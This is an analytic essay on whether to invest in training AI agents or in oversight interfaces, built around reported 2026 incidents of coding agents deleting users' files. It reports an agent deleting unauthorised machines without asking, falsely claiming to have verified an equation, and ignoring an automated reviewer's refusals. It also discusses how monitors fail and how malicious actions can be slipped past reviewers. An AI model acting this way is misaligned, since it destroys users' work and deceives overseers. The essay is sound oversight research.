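# Training AI systems for trustworthiness or redesigning the interfaces for human oversight

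## The two investments and the terms used to compare them

People who want to rely on an AI system can make it safer in two broad ways. The first is trustworthiness training, which means working on the model (the trained program that produces the answers and actions) so that it behaves reliably, honestly and within its instructions when nobody is watching. A cheaper, related option is model selection, which means testing existing models and choosing the one that behaves best. The second way is to work on the oversight interface, which is everything a person uses to inspect, approve, correct or stop the system. Money and staff time spent on one approach are not available for the other.

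A case from July 2026 illustrates the choice. OpenAI's Codex is a coding agent, a language model that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Developers who ran it with a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found that it had deleted files they wanted to keep and entire production databases, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. One developer lost nearly everything on a Mac. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that the model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given the agent full access and were running it without two protections: the sandbox, which confines the agent's commands to a walled-off part of the machine, and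 an automatic review of risky commands.

OpenAI could train the model to make this mistake less often. It could also change what the user sees just before a deletion. Techzine lists a mixture of new standing instructions to the model, a push to get users onto safer permission settings, and extra safeguards in the surrounding software. An unsigned summary, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, adds further training against destructive commands to the list, though it is the weakest of these accounts.

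### Work on the model

Testing comes first because people need it to decide which model to choose and which behaviors to train away. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 models, the safety document that accompanies their release, describes a test that places a user's own changes in the agent's working folder, where they are likely to get in the way, and checks whether the agent preserves them. Sol scored 0.83 out of 1, its smaller siblings Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73, and the older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. When the agent also had to finish the task correctly, the scores fell to 0.44 for Sol and GPT-5.5, 0.37 for Terra and 0.32 for Luna. The test is deliberately adversarial, so these scores don't show how often the models overwrite users' work in ordinary tasks.

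Which model a buyer chooses depends heavily on which test they trust. Sol beats Terra on the overwriting test, but does worse on a set of deliberately tricky office tasks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On those tasks, run without special instructions about asking permission, Sol caused some unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases and Terra in 13.5%.

If no available model is good enough, a developer can change one. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as transcripts in which an agent asks before it deletes anything. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples. The model acts, the result gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives an example involving file deletion. OpenAI's engineers had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions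 when they found edits the user had made during a job. So the engineers had a second model play the user and make conflicting edits while the agent worked, and they rewarded the agent for leaving those edits alone.

Software can check whether an edit survived. It can't so easily check whether an explanation is clear or a summary honest, and for qualities like these developers turn to human ratings. The usual procedure goes as follows. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. After many such comparisons the developer trains a separate program, the reward model, to give each answer a number *r* that predicts the choices people made. The standard assumption is that

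P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal numbers mean a coin toss, and a lead of 2 means that about 88% of raters would pick A. The developer then runs reinforcement learning with the reward model handing out the scores, usually with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. The weak point is easy to see. Raters can only reward what they can judge. If they cannot tell a careful answer from one that merely looks careful, training will push the model toward the look. Raters also do their judging at a screen, so the quality of an interface matters inside training too, well before any customer has touched the product.

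### Work on the interface

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) is the report of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines human oversight as the human activity of monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to reduce risk sufficiently. To do this effectively, a person needs access to the relevant facts, the power to change what happens, self-control, and the right intentions for the role. An interface can supply the first two but does much less for the others.

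The parts of an oversight interface act at different moments. In plan review, the agent lists the steps it intends to take and the user corrects the list before anything runs. An approval prompt comes later and asks the user to allow a single action. According to Claw Times, Codex's default mode pauses the session for the user's approval whenever the agent needs to reach outside its sandbox. A trace is the record of steps and reasons that the agent shows its user. Explanations give reasons for a particular output and are supposed to help the user judge whether it is right. Alarms call attention to something abnormal so that nobody has to watch the trace constantly, and a stop control halts the agent outright.

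Stopping an AI system helps little if the damage is already done. OpenAI describes an internal case in which a user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware). Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It stopped when the user objected, but acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might already be lost. A prompt naming the three substitutes beforehand would have given the user a chance to refuse.

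A chance is all it would have been. Docker, a company that sells software for isolating programs from one another, reprints a command with which another coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, wiped a developer's home directory:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are project folders that the agent had reason to delete. The last two characters stand for everything in the user's personal folder. Someone who sees this text in an approval prompt, perhaps after approving thirty harmless ones, has to notice those two characters and know what they mean. A better prompt would show the full path of each folder and flag the one outside the project. This is the sort of improvement interface designers have in mind, and it requires no change to the model.

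A sandbox limits what a model's errors can affect. It belongs to neither investment because it doesn't make the model less likely to err or show the user anything.

In other cases the two investments overlap, because a trace is only as reliable as the model that writes it. OpenAI trains Codex to cite terminal logs and files so that users can check what it did. Sol, however, once updated an internal research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not, and redesigning the interface would not have made that claim true.

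Permission-seeking is another mixed case. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a written instruction about when to pause and get the user's approval, and trains them to follow it. In the office tests, OpenAI found that the policy cut Sol's rate of destructive actions from 2.9% to zero. The newer GPT-6 Astra had a rate of zero without it. Across all kinds of unwanted outcome, the policy cut Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0% but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so it made much less difference for the model that already behaved better. These figures describe how models behaved in an adversarial test, and don't measure how carefully a busy person would read the approval requests.

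### Error rate, catch rate and the ways a checker fails

The error rate and the catch rate make the two investments comparable. Training mainly aims to lower the error rate, which is the share of a model's outputs or actions that are wrong or harmful before anyone checks them. Interface design mainly aims to raise the catch rate, which is the share of those errors that the reviewer notices and stops. If an agent issues 10,000 deletion commands and 20 of them are wrong, the error rate is 0.2%. If the user stops 15 of those 20, the catch rate is 75% and five wrong deletions go through.

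Nobody outside OpenAI can work out either rate for the July deletions. Sottiaux spoke of a handful of reports and said such incidents happen "extremely rarely", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. He may well be right, but calculating how often they happen requires a count of all the commands the agent ran. Calculating the catch rate requires a count of the bad commands that users stopped, and users have little reason to report a disaster that did not happen.

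The catch rate also doesn't count the correct requests that reviewers refuse. A reviewer who refuses every request catches every error but makes the agent useless. Reviewers can also overrule a model that was right, and the person and model together may then do worse than the model alone. Researchers use the term complementarity when the two do better together than either would alone.

Catch rates fall short for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Overreliance is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, as when a user reads the command above, assumes the agent is right, and clicks "approve". Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually worked. It builds up over time, so a complacent user may have stopped reading the commands weeks ago. Better explanations might reduce overreliance, but they will do little for a user who has stopped reading.

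How much this matters depends on whether errors are noticeable without checking. A missing home directory is, though by then it is too late. The equation that Sol falsely marked as verified is a silent defect, an error that causes no visible failure and is found only by active checking. When someone challenged the claim, it turned out that the script had been given the known answer.

### The cockpit version of the choice

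A form of this argument arose in aviation in the 1940s. Pilots of the P-47, the B-17 and the B-25 kept raising their wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps, and accident reports increasingly gave "pilot error" as the cause. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, a lieutenant and the only psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, was asked to explain the mistake. He immediately noticed that the wheel and flap controls were side by side and were either identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 the two controls were apart and worked differently, and its crews never made the mistake. As a wartime fix, mechanics attached a small rubber-tired wheel to the end of the wheel control and a wedge to the flap control, and crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels by mistake after landing. This account comes from Roscoe's *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*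 (1997), which he wrote largely from memory and from letters with colleagues.

No one ran a controlled experiment, and Roscoe's account includes no counts. But the comparison between aircraft and the change after the fix both suggest that cockpit design caused the errors. If carelessness had caused them, it is hard to see why C-47 crews alone would have avoided them.

Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists at the same base, made the general case in 1947. Their study, quoted in Walsh's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, covered 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, gathered through interviews and written reports. They observed that the custom was to hold engineers responsible for equipment failures and to leave pilot error to the people in charge of selection, training and operations. Fitts and Jones started instead from the premise that the design of the equipment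 and its position in the cockpit directly caused "a great many accidents". Pilots had operated the wrong control, failed to adjust one properly, forgotten one, or been unable to reach one in time. Practically all of them, whatever their experience or skill, reported sometimes making such errors. Fitts and Jones concluded that better design and placement of controls could substantially reduce the errors, and so the accidents.

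The argument depends on that finding about skill, because picking better pilots will not cure the problem if the best pilots also pull the wrong lever. Fitts and Jones (1947) found the same thing about skill in a companion report on 270 mistakes in reading instruments, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display, I*. The most common single mistake, with 36 cases, was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet. They thought proper design should eliminate most such errors, though only after a great deal more research.

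But Fitts and Jones collected only errors and had no count of the times pilots got it right. Their data show that experienced pilots make errors, but not that they make them as often as beginners, so training might still help. Fitts and Jones seem to have accepted this, since they also asked the officers responsible for pilot selection and training to review the instrument report. Roscoe similarly argues that design makes the largest and most abrupt difference, but that selection and training are easier for managers to change, and that the harder a machine is to use, the more its operators' training has to make up for it.

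The comparison with AI has an important limit, because the air forces trained the operator and designed the machine, whereas AI developers train the machine and the person at the controls now checks it. Chapanis's rubber wheel lowered the error rate by preventing a mistake, while an approval prompt relies on a person to catch the agent's mistake. The cockpit cases are therefore good evidence that design can prevent a person's slips, but much weaker evidence that it can make people good at noticing a machine's. The instrument study is closer to the modern problem, because a user who misreads a trace is in roughly the same position as a pilot who misreads an altimeter. However, the trace depends on how the AI was trained, and the altimeter had no such dependence on training.

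Roscoe also mentions that designers in that period learned to have machines monitor people, because they came to believe that people are "poor watchkeepers" and forgetful. That lesson is awkward for anyone who wants people to supervise AI.

### When the checker is also a model

Some developers have drawn the same conclusion about AI agents and assigned part of the oversight to another model. An automated reviewer is a model trained to check another model's actions, either in place of a person or before a person does. Most of the July deletions happened without this kind of protection. OpenAI describes Auto-review as a system in which a second model evaluates certain commands that would run outside the sandbox, blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and instructs the agent not to try anything substantially similar. According to Claw Times, OpenAI separates the two roles because training pushes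 the main agent to finish the user's task, and an agent under that pressure may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who trained a dedicated code-review model at OpenAI, favor automated review because coding systems now produce more code than people can thoroughly check.

Such a reviewer is hard to assign to either budget, because its quality comes from training, like the agent's, but it does the job of an approval prompt. Researchers can also compare its catch rate with a human reviewer's on the same errors. Unlike a human, it does not get tired of reading commands. However, it may share blind spots with the agent if the two were trained similarly, and it depends on the agent accepting its refusals, which Sol did not always do in OpenAI's tests.

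People also have to leave the trained reviewer switched on. Most of the users who lost their files in July had been running Codex without it. OpenAI then began steering users toward safer permission settings, using the interface to get the reviewer switched back on.

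## How error rates and human checking combine

An error gets through when the model makes it and the reviewer then misses it. If *p* is the error rate and *d* the catch rate, the reviewer misses a share 1 − *d* of the errors, and the share of all tasks that end in an uncaught error is

p(1 − d)

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, subtract the same expression from 1 to get the accuracy of the finished work, 1 − p(1 − d).

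In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks and a reviewer catches 60% of them, so 40 get through. If the developer trains the model to make only 50 errors, 20 get through. If the developer instead improves the review screen so that the reviewer catches 80% of the original 100, 20 also get through. Both changes halve the number of missed errors, because that number is the error count multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. Raising the catch rate from 98% to 99% would also halve it, since the share missed falls from 2% to 1%.

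So far the reviewer has stayed equally alert. Suppose instead that the reviewer pays less attention when there are half as many errors to see, and the catch rate drops to 40%. Then 30 of the 50 errors get through. Training has still helped, but only half as much as the developer expected.

There is a limit to how much damage this can do. If training divides the error rate by *k* and the catch rate changes from *d* to *d′*, fewer errors get through than before as long as

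(p/k)(1 − d′) < p(1 − d), which is the same as d′ > 1 − k(1 − d)

If training halves the number of errors and the reviewer originally caught 60% of them, the right-hand side is 20%, so the catch rate could fall from 60% to 20% before training made matters worse. Once *k* exceeds 1/(1 − d), the right-hand side is negative, and no catch rate is that low. The developer could then remove the reviewer and still let fewer errors through than before training. With an original catch rate of 60%, this happens when *k* exceeds 2.5. If the original model made 100 errors, 40 got past the reviewer, and the trained model makes fewer than 40 in total.

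This is reassuring mainly when reviewers are mediocre. If a reviewer catches 99% of errors, the AI system's error rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold before checking became unnecessary.

### Why reviewers catch less as automation improves

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives a reason to expect *d* to fall along with *p*. It discusses chemical plants and flight decks, where engineers had given routine control to machines and left an operator to watch for trouble. Bainbridge pointed out that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly.

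Bainbridge argued that reliable automation makes it harder for people both to notice errors and to act on them. She cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Automation complacency adds to the problem, and requiring operators to keep a written log does not cure it, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Alarms can replace constant watching, but someone then has to notice when an alarm fails.

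Acting on the problem is no easier, because manual skills fade without use and an operator who has only been watching has no detailed picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this, and usually takes over because something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training. This training is an extra cost for anyone dividing a budget between model and interface, and it grows as the model improves.

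Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, later generalized this as the "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less its overseers know about what is happening and the less able they are to step in. Her *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) attributes this loss of awareness to poor displays, complacency, lapses of vigilance, and people thinking less about work they are not doing themselves. She expects AI to make it worse because people find it hard to see what a learned system bases its behavior on. Overseers also cannot be relied on to notice that they have lost awareness. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness barely matched objective measures of it.

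Neither author gives a curve relating *d* to the error rate. The conundrum gives only the direction in which *d* moves, but whether the training was worth paying for depends on whether halving the errors lowers *d* by two percentage points or by fifty. Psychologists have tried to measure the effect in the laboratory.

The catch rate can also fall without any change in the reviewer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of the 100 errors are obvious and 40 are subtle, and that the reviewer catches all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. If training then removes 50 obvious errors, the error rate halves, but the same 40 subtle errors get through and the catch rate drops from 60% to 20%. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli studied a software monitor that checked a self-driving car's controller, so boredom cannot explain their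 results. Further training of the controller could make the monitor less effective, and in some cases it made the vehicle less safe even though the controller's own behavior became safer.

### Checking less because it no longer pays

A reviewer may also check less for a perfectly good reason. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible person should spend checking an AI's draft. The draft contains an error with probability *p*. Finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of having missed it shrinks exponentially as the checking goes on. Repairing an error costs *R* minutes if the worker finds it, and an error that escapes costs someone *c* minutes later. The worker should continue until one more minute of checking saves less than a minute of expected trouble, which happens when

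p(1 − d) = κ / (c − R)

The left-hand side is the share of errors that get through, and the right-hand side does not contain *p*. So a better model makes the work faster, as Lijo says, but does not change the share of errors that get past a worker who judges the model correctly. This holds until the model is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which puts the escape rate at about 0.85%. If the model errs in 10% of drafts, the worker should check for about 12 minutes and will catch about 92% of the errors. If it errs in 2%, the worker should check for about 4 minutes and will catch about 58%. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after checking. The finished work improves only when the model's error rate falls below 0.85%, and by then the worker has stopped checking. Starting from 10%, the error rate must fall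 by a factor of about 12 to reach that point, which is 1/(1 − d) again.

By contrast, if a clearer display halves the time it takes to find an error, the escape rate also halves. Until the model is good enough to leave unchecked, spending on training therefore speeds up the work without making it safer, as spending on the interface would. This result rests on the strong assumptions that the worker knows the model's error rate and treats a cost to someone else as their own. The exact result also depends on how detection improves with time, and Lijo found that the escape rate drifts under other detection curves.

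A worker who thinks the model's error rate is a tenth of what it really is will let ten times as many errors through, provided the believed rate is still high enough to make checking worthwhile. With Lijo's figures, this worker appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the later trouble is counted. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer that checked drafts of financial briefs. When given an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. This isn't direct evidence about people, but it does show a reviewer getting worse purely because of what it believed about the model.

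Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion differently in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a worker divides limited effort among projects. A better AI always improves the joint result if the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, but it can make the result worse over some range of AI ability if the worker overestimates it.

Yin and colleagues consider a reviewer who receives a reward for each correct output. Extra care earns the reviewer more only when the AI has made an error, so if errors become half as common, the employer has to double the reward to get the same care. Under any payment that is linear in accuracy, the expected cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Nonlinear schemes based only on accuracy may slow this growth, but the cost still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero.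 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had found a version of this earlier. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they concluded that managers may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, show how that could happen. In one version of their model, the human and the organization want the same thing, the AI has the final say, and the human's effort falls one for one as the AI's chance of finding the best option rises. If the best possible outcome is worth 1, the organization gets 1 with no AI, 0.75 with an AI that finds the best option half the time, and 1 again only with a perfect AI. This version overstates human ability, though, because it assumes that the human would always find the best option without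 the AI. In effect, the catch rate starts at 100%, so 1/(1 − d) is infinite and only a perfect AI can make up for losing such a reviewer. Real reviewers start with a lower catch rate, although Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters with a better AI judged job applications less accurately than recruiters with a worse one.

Yin and colleagues propose keeping the good AI and planting errors in its output. The reviewer knows how often errors are planted but not where, and earns a bonus for each one they correct. The incentive to check then depends on the size of the bonus and the share of planted errors, not on *p*. Bainbridge had warned against a similar approach, arguing that operators will not trust a system whose failure rate has been artificially raised. The two positions are compatible if reviewers can separate planted errors from real ones when they judge the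 AI, but it isn't obvious that they can.

### Errors that the reviewer and the model share

The formula p(1 − d) is exact only if *d* is the share of this model's errors that the reviewer catches. Multiplying the model's error rate by the reviewer's general miss rate underestimates how many errors get through when the same tasks are hard for both.

Suppose half of 1,000 tasks are easy and half are hard (the figures are again invented). The model errs on 2% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hard ones, an average of 10%. The reviewer would miss an error on 10% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones, an average of 40%. So 1 error gets through on the easy tasks and 63 on the hard ones, 64 in all, whereas multiplying the averages gives only 40. The reviewer therefore catches 36% of the errors, not 60%. The gap of 24 per 1,000 tasks is the covariance, which measures how far the two failure rates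 vary together. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general rule that when the model and reviewer work separately on each case, the rate at which both fail equals the product of their average failure rates plus this covariance.

One study examined software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader, who then makes the decision. In its numerical example, which is invented but uses realistic magnitudes, 90% of cancers are easy to spot and 10% are difficult, and the reader and software together miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's errors tenfold on the easy cancers lowers this only to 18.7%. The same cut on the difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though they are one-ninth as common. This is because readers do almost as well on easy cancers without a correct mark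 as with one, whereas they miss 90% of difficult cancers when the software fails and 40% when it succeeds. A developer who tracked only the software's average error rate would focus on the easy cancers, where improvements help less.

In the X-ray example, better software can reduce the pair's missed cancers only to the rate at which readers miss them when the software is right. Going lower would require better readers. An approval prompt has no such limit, because the person only has to stop the agent's errors and adds no misses of their own. However, approval has a drawback that the X-ray example leaves out.

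### Review time as a budget

Checking takes time. The number of errors that get through is N × p(1 − d), where *N* is the number of tasks, and people tend to give a better model more tasks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half, even though each review is more accurate. The example assumes that the agency can keep reviewing at the same standard, which is optimistic. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that agents at Stripe, the payments company, produce more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week, which people still review. If a proper review takes half an hour, which is a guess, that would be full-time work for 16 people. We can't tell from the weekly total how carefully anyone reads the changes.

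*The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns regulated firms, argues that a tool can pay for itself under full review when checking its output takes much less work than doing the task, as with copying fields out of documents. The tool does not pay for itself when checking takes nearly as much thought as making the decision.

Most organizations therefore review only some of the output. The catch rate is then the share of errors that reach a reviewer multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer stops. Sending more items to the reviewer raises the first share but may lower the second. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. An automatic guard decided which actions to send to a reviewer, who was perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews and then lost two percentage points of reliability with each additional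 review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer could manage 25 reviews before tiring, sending every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50 reviews, the best share to send was 72%.

Turan acknowledges that the result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which nobody fitted to data from real people. The high percentages also reflect a weak guard and a hard set of actions. Still, an unnecessary approval prompt does harm even when the user answers it correctly, because it uses up attention the user may need for a later prompt. Turan's simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time.

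*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a mathematical study of several agents that share one human, finds that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well agents use that person's attention. If agents can withdraw a question once they have found the answer themselves, the best policy may be to ask more often, and the total cost in the model still falls.

Training affects this budget too, and not only by lowering the error rate. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and the cases with low confidence went to a clinician. If *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* the success rate on those, and *h* the success rate on the reviewed cases, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

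c × a + (1 − c) × h

Two agents, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, had nearly the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required clinicians to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. A buyer who compared only error rates would see no reason to prefer Sonnet 5. Chatrath and colleagues explain such gaps in review rates by how well an agent's signals identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Their method allows an evaluator to assume the clinicians' success rate instead of measuring it, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

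### Wrong refusals and severe errors

The catch rate leaves out wrong refusals, which matter more as the model improves. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly refuses 5% of correct actions. With 100 errors in 1,000 actions, the reviewer stops 60 bad actions and 45 good ones. If training cuts the errors to 10, the same reviewer stops 6 bad actions and about 50 good ones. Most of the refusals are now wrong, so a user might reasonably decide the check is no longer worth the interruption and switch it off.

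People may not agree on which refusals were wrong. Turan had language models play three kinds of reviewer and label the 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more closely, but if they disagreed nearly as much, both *p* and *d* would depend on whose judgment the evaluator used.

Finally, the formula ignores severity and counts a misnamed file the same as a deleted production database. If 95 of the 100 errors in the earlier example of 1,000 tasks are minor and 5 are severe, a 60% catch rate lets through 38 minor errors and 2 severe ones. Training that removes 50 minor errors and no severe ones reduces this to 18 minor and 2 severe. An interface that highlights dangerous actions, raising the catch rate for severe errors to 80%, instead leaves 38 minor and 1 severe. Training lets fewer errors through, 20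 against 39. But if a severe error does as much harm as 100 minor ones, the interface does better, because the remaining errors do as much harm as 138 minor ones, against 218 after training.

Choosing between the two investments means trading one severe error against 20 minor ones, so the ranking changes when a severe error is 20 times as bad as a minor one. In Turan's table, letting a catastrophic action through counts ten times as much as letting through one that only needed approval. At that ratio, training would still be the better investment. Turan chose these weights by judgment, and anyone else who uses the formula for a decision will have to do the same. Chatrath and colleagues let an evaluator set a separate limit on the chance of a specified severe event, which avoids having to assign it a weight.

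Severity can also favor careful review in general. *Queue & AI* (2026) notes that in some kinds of work, longer checking may find the worst errors first, so the remaining errors do less harm on average. But training can target severe errors too. If it had removed the 5 severe errors in the example and left all 95 minor ones, the harm would have fallen to 38, well below the level reached with the interface. OpenAI tried something like this when it rewarded Codex for leaving users' edits alone.

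## Arguments for training and arguments for interfaces

The formula p(1 − d) gives no reason in advance to prefer either training or interfaces, so anyone who prefers one has to argue that investing in it is cheaper, has longer-lasting effects, or matters for some reason besides the number of errors that get through.

### The case for training

A developer trains a model once, and every copy then behaves in the new way. When OpenAI rewarded Codex for leaving users' edits alone, users benefited without having to learn or read anything. A better approval prompt can also reach every user in a single update, but it helps only those who read it, and they have to give it their attention every time. So the advantage of training lies more in the effort it saves users than in the number of users it reaches.

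Faults also spread just as quickly. On OpenAI's test of preserving users' changes, Sol did slightly worse than the older GPT-5.5. If the same is true in ordinary work, everyone who switched to the newer model became slightly more likely to lose their edits. Human reviewers fail more independently, because one reviewer who stops reading does not cause the others to stop.

Trained behavior also doesn't weaken when a human overseer gets tired. Some of the best support for this argument comes from people who want more spending on human overseers. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way companies now build and deploy agents makes overseers worse at their job. They apply Bainbridge's warnings about lapsing attention and fading skill to people who approve an agent's actions. The evidence for the loss of expertise is uneven. It includes users'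 own accounts of mental decline and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but neither measures how often overseers catch an agent's mistakes.

People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engine users evaluate results, whereas agent users have to authorize actions, which requires keeping track of a plan as the agent carries it out.

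They also answer a bolder claim, that better-trained models will make human oversight obsolete. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now, and that perfect agents are unrealistic because a system flexible enough for users with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. But the claim can hold without perfect agents, since a model that makes few enough errors does better alone than the old model and its reviewer did together. Regulations do require oversight, but that doesn't establish what would make companies' systems safer.

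Their more practical answer is that some safeguards work even when the reviewer is tired. An employer can enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and audit past decisions. It can also plant known errors and retrain the reviewers who miss them, or watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start aiming for good scores instead of careful review. These safeguards also take staff time for as long as the system runs, which somewhat supports the argument about running costs.

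Another reason to prefer training is that agents produce plans, commands and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them. One reply is that people do not have to oversee everything as it happens. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers look at results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Systemic oversight can cope with large volumes, and it would suit a hiring tool that slowly drifts toward unfair decisions. But it would not stop an agent from deleting someone's home directory, because the review happens after the damage is done.

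Requiring a person to check an algorithm's output can even do harm by giving false assurance. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green argues that the evidence suggests they cannot. If so, the requirement leaves the algorithm's faults in place but makes the algorithm easier to defend, because an agency can point to the official who has the final say. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official. An agency that worries about an algorithm's mistakes should therefore improve the algorithm or stop using it.

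Time pressure adds to the problem. Green later remarked that overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review, as quoted in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025). Johann Laux, who researches oversight law at Oxford, said on a 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear there is a human in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

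This is a strong argument against relying on human review by default, but a weaker one for training, because a good test score can also give false assurance. Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Green doubts that better design of the oversight role would be enough by itself.

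His conclusion may also not apply well to some AI agents. Many government algorithms make predictions that an official cannot check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. By contrast, a user who sees the full path of a folder can look inside it before approving an agent's request to delete it.

### The case for interfaces

Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to handle requests nobody has spelled out step by step, so nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail. Testing long sequences also costs far more than testing single answers, and most organizations that deploy agents can't afford reliable coverage. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people have to judge an agent's actions while it runs. Gaube and colleagues add that a system's performance can decline over time, so even a thorough test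 may go out of date.

A developer can estimate an error rate from a representative sample of real tasks, without testing every situation. But the sample can easily miss rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of showing no catastrophe. The argument from untestability is therefore right that some severe errors will survive testing. Users may not notice these errors either, because a situation that surprised the developers may well be new to the user too. A sandbox or a backup limits the damage even if nobody notices the error.

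For many tasks, a test cannot settle what counts as an error. A long document or a piece of code often has no single correct version, and users want different things. Turan's three simulated reviewers disagreed widely about which agent actions were safe. People also change their minds as they work. Suppose someone asks an agent to clear out old drafts and then, on seeing the list, decides to keep one. The agent's plan matched the request, and no training could have taught it a preference the user had not yet formed. An interface that shows the list before the agent deletes anything lets the user keep that draft.

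Training can still do part of this work by teaching a model to ask when a request is ambiguous. Many standards also do not shift. For example, almost no one who asks for a temporary folder wants to lose their personal folder. The argument from subjective standards is therefore strongest for matters of taste and judgment, and it gives little reason to use human attention on errors everyone would recognize.

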